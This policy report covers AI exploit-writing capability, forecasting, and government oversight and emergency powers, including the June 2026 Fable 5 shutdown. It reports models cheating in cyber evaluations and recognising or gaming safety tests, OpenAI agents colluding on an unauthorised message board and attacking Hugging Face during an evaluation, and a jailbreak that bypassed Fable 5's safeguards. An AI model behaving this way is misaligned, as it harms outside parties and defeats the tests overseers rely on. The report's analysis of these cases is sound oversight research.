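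Standard tests would not have given much warning either. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws that a model must reproduce from a description, the score of Anthropic's models rose from 0.67 with Opus 4.6 to 0.83 with Mythos Preview. On Cybench, a collection of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved every problem Anthropic gave it, so the test could not measure further improvement. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, say that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit-writing was hard enough to show what it could do.

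Two harder tests soon appeared. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious result, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. Only one other model achieved this, on two flaws and with the help of proprietary software. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in widely used programs, Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times using the intended flaw, compared with 15 times for Opus 4.6.

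Anthropic also looked for a change in its general rate of progress. It combined each model's results on hundreds of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score, then compared how fast its best models' scores rose before and after a chosen date. Progress was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after that date, depending on the date chosen. The range is wide because the calculation used only a few models and few benchmarks were hard enough for the newest one. Anthropic attributes the change to specific advances by its human researchers, which it does not describe publicly.

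In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi gives a simpler reason to expect a result above the trend. Mythos is larger than its predecessors, so it gained from its size as well as from the usual improvements over time. If this is right, the jump was fairly predictable for anyone who knew that Anthropic was training a much larger model and that the training was going well.

### How far ahead of the trend was it?

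Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and its release caused no catastrophe. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, collects the public evidence and combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, into an index.

Few models have taken every test, so a plain average would favor those that took the easy ones. Epoch AI's general method, which it adapted for the cyber index, estimates test difficulty and model ability together on one scale, so a model can get a score from whichever tests it has taken. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores since early 2025 and measured how many months ahead of the line each new model was.

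Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Both models clearly beat the trend, but their intervals overlap, so the gap of about four months between the two companies is uncertain.

Some of the disagreement with the sceptics came from confusion over versions. Testers had examined an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5. The seven-month figure refers to the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April. Several benchmarks in the early comparisons were also so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

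Much of the jump in the index comes from only a few tests: ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's simulated networks and Anthropic's own benchmark of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that handle cryptocurrency. Anthropic itself ran the Mythos Preview trials for the first two, though the ExploitBench team checked those results. Still, the tests come from several independent groups and their results agree, so the evidence of a large gain in AI's ability to write exploits is strong.

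The evidence of a gain in finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million worth of free use at the time. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The security company AISLE says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic advertised.

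A harder test was curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its code is among the most heavily audited in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the tools he had used before. This is good evidence that the older tools worked well on curl, but weaker evidence about code that nobody has examined so carefully.

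XBOW, a company that tests its customers' security by attacking them, was more impressed by Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in XBOW's tests the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. Yet XBOW thought giving a GPT-5.5 system more time would often produce equal or better results for less money. So Mythos Preview is probably better at finding flaws in a single attempt, but its advantage on a fixed budget is doubtful. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in this work are fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws are serious, which save time for the people who check each report.

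### What the British institute's tests showed

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview on two simulated networks, known as cyber ranges. One, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. The other, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, covers the earlier version of the model. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, adds the newer one.

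| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts; 22 steps on average | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |

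Each checkpoint made only ten attempts, so luck could explain much of the difference between three successes and six. The newer checkpoint was also the first to complete Cooling Tower, which is stronger evidence that it was better. The earlier checkpoint got stuck in the part of Cooling Tower that resembles an ordinary office network, so its failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

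The simple arithmetic assumes that all 32 steps are equally hard. If they were, Opus 4.6, which averaged 16 steps, should have finished about one attempt in five. It never finished, probably because a few difficult steps held it back. In such cases, a capability can appear quickly once a new model can complete those steps, so a forecaster who knows which steps stop current models has a better idea of what to watch.

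None of these networks had defenders watching for intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It could fail and try again, which is when repeated attempts help most. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once given access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which is another reason for caution because cheating can inflate a model's score.

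AISI measures its longer trend with a separate set of shorter tasks. It estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would make the tasks nearly three times as long and the second nearly six times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either rate predicted.

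AISI cannot say how large the jump was. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, even with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI considers low. Too few tasks were long enough to show where the model would begin to fail. AISI also does not know whether the two models mark a faster trend or an isolated break from the old one.

### What could anyone have predicted?

Results published before April 2026 showed that AI was becoming capable at hacking. AISI reported that models had gone from apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025. The independent evaluator METR found similar growth in software engineering, where the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every four months. A government would have been right to begin strengthening its networks in 2025 on this evidence.

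The same evidence was a poor guide to how large the jump would be and when it would come. The main British estimate of the rate of progress nearly doubled in three months and was soon out of date again. In February 2026, the month Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. That was a fair summary of what scientists knew, but officials could not use it to decide whether to spend money that spring.

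The field in which the jump occurred was only partly predictable. Cybersecurity was an obvious candidate, but the largest improvement was in writing exploits, at which Opus 4.6 had almost always failed. The improvement in finding flaws, which older models already did well, was much less clear. Anthropic judged that the new model changed the overall risk from chemical and biological weapons little. A government could not have known from a general forecast of better models to prioritize cybersecurity over biology, or repairing flaws over finding them.

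The two readings of the case are compatible. Mythos Preview continued a trend whose direction was visible, but nearly everything an official would need to set a deadline came as a surprise.

A forecast can still be useful without predicting the exact date. It should name an event that testers can observe, such as a model completing The Last Ones in at least three of ten attempts on a budget of 100 million tokens. It should give the chance of this within six months, a year and two years, and say which earlier results, such as the average number of steps completed, would change those figures. Testers also need to repeat their tests on later checkpoints, because results can improve from one to the next, as they did between the two versions of Mythos Preview.

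Officials also need to know how far off such forecasts tend to be. Suppose the trend puts a capability twelve months away and the defence against it takes six months to build. A government that trusts the trend will start in month six. If the capability comes seven months early, which is Epoch AI's central estimate for Mythos Preview, it will arrive in month five, before the work has begun. To be ready in time, the government would have to have started a month ago. Starting early wastes money if the capability comes late or never comes, so this favours defences that are cheap or useful anyway, such as installing security updates promptly.

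The forecast should also cover how soon other people will have the capability, because that determines the warning time. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models at the level of Mythos would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Officials can plan for that period, but "widely available" could mean several things. By September, Anthropic was offering Claude Fable 5.1, a later model of the same class, for general use with safeguards against dangerous cybersecurity tasks (*System Card*, 2026), so ordinary customers could use it, but not freely for hacking.

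AISI found in July that two recent open-weight models performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the same gap holds for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would match it between August and November 2026, although matching a model so far ahead of the trend may take longer. Software companies can use a rough forecast like this to estimate how long they have to repair their products.

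Even a good public forecast would have lacked the most informative facts. Anthropic knew the model's size and how its training was going, and from 24 February its staff could test the model by giving it a program to attack.

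## How can a government find out before release?

Anthropic's staff had six weeks to study Mythos Preview before the public learned of its abilities. To use such a period, a government has to learn of the capability from the developer or from someone the developer has told. It can test the model itself, require the company to report, or talk to the company's employees. The United States has relied mainly on tests that companies agree to.

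### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up the following process with other agencies.

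1. The agencies develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model still under development meets the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting officials who include the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
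4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

Developers can decline to take part. The order states that its section on testing does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new law from Congress to impose one lawfully. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck says voluntary review is the most AI review the executive can legally carry out without Congress.

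The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to partners, which normally happens before the public release. Anthropic's partners received Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the government's access would have begun on 8 March at the earliest, 12 days after Anthropic's staff started using the model. An earlier draft of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, which would have moved the earliest date to 7 January, when there may have been little to test. The order sets a maximum of 30 days but no minimum.

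Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The large companies have read it, but *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most open-source developers did not get a preview. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House then declined to produce key documents.

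Classifying the test questions makes sense because a developer could otherwise train a model to do well or badly on them. The reason for keeping the rules of participation secret is less clear. Conner writes in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has a copy of the framework, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain could lose much of its own warning about dangerous capabilities, since AISI tests American models.

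The NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing a trusted partner. The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds it unclear what resources the agencies will have for developing the tests.

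### Testing agreements with CAISI

The government was already testing models before the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that CAISI announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the new administration. In May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

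NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can see what someone could do with the model after jailbreaking it or stealing its weights. Specialists from other agencies can join the tests, some of which can take place in classified facilities, so findings can quickly reach people who know how an attacker would use them.

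CAISI's agreements are broader than the order because they cover capabilities relevant to national security in general, but they are still voluntary. The announcement does not specify how long before release CAISI receives a model, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### Reports that the law requires

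Several American states and the European Union require developers to report certain information. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The RAISE Act will cover developers with annual revenue above $500 million and carry fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to the trade publication The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

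| Law | What the developer must do | When |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a public safety authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| California, SB 53 | Send the same office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets |
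| New York, RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents to the state | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Notify the European Commission of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations | Within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that the model will reach it |
| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents involving such a model to the Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay |

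The fastest reports concern incidents, and discovering a capability usually isn't one. California's definition covers catastrophic harm, injuries or deaths from loss of control of a model or from stolen weights, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A company whose own tests show that a model can write exploits has not had an incident under this definition. The summaries of internal risk are closer to what a government needs, but the entire six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could fall between two of them. An annual audit can show whether a company's procedures work, but it is too infrequent to warn of a particular model.

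State reporting requirements may not last either. In March 2026 the administration sent Congress a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws, but Congress has not passed it.

The European rule on computing power applies before anyone has to know what a model can do. Officials would learn that a company was training an unusually large model, which could have helped make Mythos Preview less surprising. Its weakness is that a smaller model can also acquire a dangerous skill.

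The AI Act also created a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert sets out the facts and their reasons, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer or evaluate the model. The panel can send an alert without the developer's consent, and the danger does not have to be on an official list, so the panel could raise one that no existing test measures. But its members have no routine access to unreleased models, so they are more likely to notice a capability soon after release, or to recognise from one company's model what its competitors' next models will be able to do.

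### What employees and early users know

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a government agency regularly interview employees of frontier AI companies, as agencies do in nuclear security and aviation. In one of its scenarios, some employees think a new system threatens national security but don't know whom to contact or at what point anyone would take them seriously. The proposal therefore includes a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency. It also includes auditors who work inside the companies with privileged access to security information, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants.

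Interviews can uncover capabilities that nobody has written a test for. An official who had asked Anthropic's engineers in March 2026 what had surprised them might have heard about colleagues with no security training who got working exploits overnight. Asking takes little effort, and the answer may come weeks before a formal report. However, Wasil and colleagues argue from scenarios and other industries, and the comparison with nuclear power is imperfect. A nuclear inspector knows what a failing pump looks like, but an interviewer at an AI company would have to recognise the importance of something new, possibly from an offhand remark. Interviewers would need considerable technical knowledge, and employees would need permission to speak freely.

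Early users can also warn a government. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) reports that American officials showed interest in restricting AI risks after large companies with early access to Mythos warned that it could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. The warning was useful because the companies understood their own systems, but it depended on Anthropic choosing to give them access.

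### What the tests leave out

The order's classified benchmarks measure only cyber skills, so they would not detect other dangerous abilities. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but had only ordinary hacking ability would not become a covered frontier model, and the order would give the government no early access to it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such cases are likely because they expect training for biological research to produce abilities useful for chemical and biological weapons, much as training in coding produced hacking skill.

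CAISI can look for dangerous capabilities under its broader agreements, but someone still has to think of them and design a test. Testers can reduce this problem by giving specialists from many fields time to explore a model without a fixed list of tasks. The specialists would find more, but their results would be harder to compare between models.

A review that is short or uses little computing power can miss even a capability that testers expect, as AISI's experience with token limits suggests. The Congressional Research Service says the order's possible gaps include insufficient time, narrow criteria and developers who decline to participate.

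Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May 2026, although the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) counts both among American companies developing frontier models. A small developer can stay out of a voluntary scheme without attracting much attention. This matters most for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. Keeping the framework's rules from those developers is likely to discourage them from volunteering.

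### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, a later Anthropic model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

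During automated audits of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and scored each transcript from 1 to 10, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, which means that treating the situation as a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without one, it is hard to say how far to discount the results.

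OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. The tests examined how an agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, responds to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. Correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

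This is partly reassuring, since the tests made the models look less safe than they were in use. But the study measured conduct, and a government looking for dangerous capabilities mostly needs to measure skill. It worries that a model will perform below its real ability. None of these findings shows a model hiding a hacking skill from testers, but they do show that how a model interprets a test can change its score, which gives officials another reason to distrust a low score.

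Chinese models have the same problem. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that their evaluation awareness rose within a few months from almost nothing to near the level of American models.

Testers can make their tasks look more like ordinary work, and they can compare the results with what happens in real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. A government would need the developer's data to make that comparison. CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models after release as well as before. Assessments after release help with the next model but come too late to warn of the current model's dangers.

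### Developers who fear a crackdown

Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe a developer that finds dangerous biological capabilities in its next model. If no law requires the company to tell the government and its executives expect a harsh response, they may say nothing, and officials would lose time they could have spent preparing defences. The government would then regulate what it happened to hear about and miss whatever companies concealed.

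Events in June 2026 gave companies some reason for fear. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview's abilities openly. On 12 June, ten days after the order stated that it created no licensing power, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company's Mythos and Fable models out of public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the testing framework is voluntary in name only. If so, companies that volunteer a model for testing also give officials grounds to hold it back. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about whether the scheme can work while developers remain unsure what they are giving up.

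OpenAI, however, told the government about its plans and GPT-5.6's capabilities before the launch, which is some evidence against the theory that fear keeps companies silent. A developer that intends to sell a model to millions of people can expect someone to discover its abilities, and it would probably be treated worse if officials learned that it had known about them. Fear is more likely to keep companies silent about models they use only internally. It may also discourage them from running tests whose results they would rather not know. Nobody outside the companies can count such cases, so there is little direct evidence either way.

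The usual answer to concealment is to protect employees who report it. California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. These rules make concealment riskier for executives, because any of several employees could lawfully report the danger.

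The protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it might not cover an engineer on another team who discovers a dangerous capability by accident. Extending it to everyone who works on a model, including contractors, would be an easy improvement. Employees also need to know which office to call, which is the purpose of Wasil and colleagues' hotline. Whistleblower laws do not reassure a company that is willing to report but expects a ban in return. Such a company would need some assurance that disclosing a capability will not bring harsher treatment than concealing it.

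### Harm before release

All reviews tied to release assume that a model cannot do much damage while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined an attack lasting several days. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

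The attack harmed another company without any customer asking for it or any outsider misusing the model. A government review in the month before release would not have stopped it, because the attack happened during testing. Outsiders also learned the details slowly. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR published their account on 26 August.

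Moving the tests into a government laboratory would not remove this danger. AISI (2026) reports that in the same month, models in its own cybersecurity evaluations took unauthorised actions against real people outside the tests, although no harm resulted.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use internally, which a review at deployment does not address. A company may use a model for months to write software or do research before selling it, or may never sell it. During that time an employee could misuse the model, an intruder could steal its weights, or the model could act outside its instructions.

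A government would get earlier warning if developers had to notify it when they began using a model internally. Anthropic already held a 24-hour review before letting its staff use Mythos Preview widely, and a rule could require a developer to send officials the results of such a review the same day. For Mythos Preview, officials would have had about six weeks' warning before the announcement. The developer could at first send a short notice, explaining what the model did better than its predecessor and what staff had not yet tested. But officials would receive many notices about harmless models, and they would have to protect valuable commercial secrets from spies. If the developer also had to send a second notice before any test that lets a model attack computer systems, officials could check that it had contained the model properly.

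## What can a government stop within days?

A government that learns of a dangerous capability a few days before or after a model's release has no time to pass a new law, so it has to use existing ones. Legislators wrote most of these to deal with patents, bombs or shipments of goods. Four American legal powers and one European power could apply to a capability that a model's developer did not seek. The United States used one of them in June 2026, when it made Anthropic's two most capable models unavailable worldwide about a day after hearing of a problem.

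### Emergency powers already in law

The Patent Office still issues secrecy orders like the one George Davida received in 1978. According to a Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025), the Commissioner for Patents must issue an order if the head of an interested agency considers publication harmful to national security. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* reports that the mildest orders forbid only export, while the strictest treat the application as classified. An order can cover even a private person's invention made without government money.

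The number of new secrecy orders rose in fiscal year 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* lists 356 that year, up from 125 the year before, and 6,471 orders in force at the end of the year. The system was still in use in 2026, when the Patent Office asked for public comments on renewing its forms, according to PolicyRisk's *USPTO Seeks Input on Secret Patent and Export License Forms*. But a developer can train and release an AI model without applying for a patent, in which case the Patent Office has no application to keep secret.

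The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, making information about the design of nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The law applies even if no official has noticed the information or issued an order, though the government may have to go to court to enforce it. In 1979 the government obtained an injunction to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the rule is compatible with free speech.

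The nuclear rule remains in force, but it would be hard to copy. Congress wrote it for a narrow subject whose danger everyone understood after Hiroshima. A similar rule for hacking would make it a crime for security engineers to tell each other about flaws, and Congress could not write one for a capability that nobody had yet imagined.

The US Commerce Department controls exports mainly through a list of items, and a new technology may not be on it. Since 2012 the department has had a temporary category, 0Y521, for unlisted items that offer a significant military or intelligence advantage. In 2020 it used the category for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite images. The Defense and State Departments must agree before Commerce adds an item, and Commerce has to publish the rule, which shows foreign governments what the US government considers valuable.

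Commerce can act faster by privately telling one exporter, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before it issued broader public rules. The company has no chance to comment beforehand. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of agency actions, so a challenger has to argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

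Only the European power was written for AI models. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began on 2 August 2026, too late for the events of June. The Commission must hear a company before fining it, so a developer that refused could probably keep selling a model for weeks. A recall would also do little to stop people using an open-weight model.

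| Power | Trigger | Speed | Duration | Appeal | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | An agency head considers publication harmful | Depends on a patent application; Davida's order came six months after his | One year, renewable | To the agency, then the Commerce Secretary | Disclosure by the applicant |
| Nuclear secrecy rule | Someone creates the information | Automatic, but stopping a publisher may take a court order | Until the government declassifies it | Through the courts | Nuclear information, whoever creates it |
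| Temporary export classification | Agencies agree that an unlisted item gives a significant advantage | On publication of the rule | One year, with possible extensions | Mainly to Commerce | Exports to every country except Canada |
| Licence letter to one company | Commerce sees a risk of dangerous use abroad | On delivery | Until Commerce withdraws it | Mainly to Commerce | That company's exports |
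| EU restriction or recall | The Commission considers it "necessary and appropriate" | No fixed timetable | No fixed limit | EU courts | The EU market |

The letter is the only one of the five that can realistically stop a commercial AI model within a day, but it legally covers only exports.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Government testers had spent the previous weeks trying to defeat these safeguards. Officials had then approved the release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*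 (2026). A similar source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said only that officials did not object.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a jailbreak and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. At least five more companies called officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

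The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of an unexplained national security threat. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and that other officials called the controls a last resort. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Fox Business, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be partly right, since Anthropic could have been willing to fix the model but not to withdraw it in the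 meantime.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" and wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

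Americans could still legally use both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it obeyed but disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

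By Sunday 14 June, Anthropic had sent senior technical staff to Washington. The same day, in an open letter, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. The talks reached an impasse on Tuesday. On Thursday 18 June, a letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) said that his action seemed to be a significant new use of export law.

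On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington. It asked a judge to cancel the order and indicated it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reports. No judge ruled on its arguments. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, which represented the company.

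Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Some accounts, including Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), date the return to 30 June because they count from the end of the controls.

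Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The lack of a required review helps explain how Lutnick could act so quickly. It also meant that no formal process obliged anyone to consider how the shutdown would affect companies using Mythos 5 to defend their networks.

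### How strong was the security case?

The government had a serious argument. Anthropic itself had said that Mythos-class models were too dangerous to release to the public, and only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. A technique that removed those safeguards would have given anyone with an account the hacking skills Anthropic was trying to restrict. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The warning also came from a company that understood the technology and had a financial stake in Anthropic's success.

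Officials also wanted time to prepare. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that one told Axios the models had to stay locked down until the government's national security agencies had strengthened their own defences, which could happen within weeks. The agencies needed more time to respond than the warning gave them, and a shutdown would reduce the difference. This is a better argument than the jailbreak alone, because it would apply even if Amazon's technique were minor. But it also applied on 9 June, when Anthropic released the model after weeks of government testing.

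Anthropic answered that the technique did very little. By its account, Amazon's researchers asked Fable 5 to read particular code and fix any flaws, and the model found a few minor ones that were already known. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could write it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

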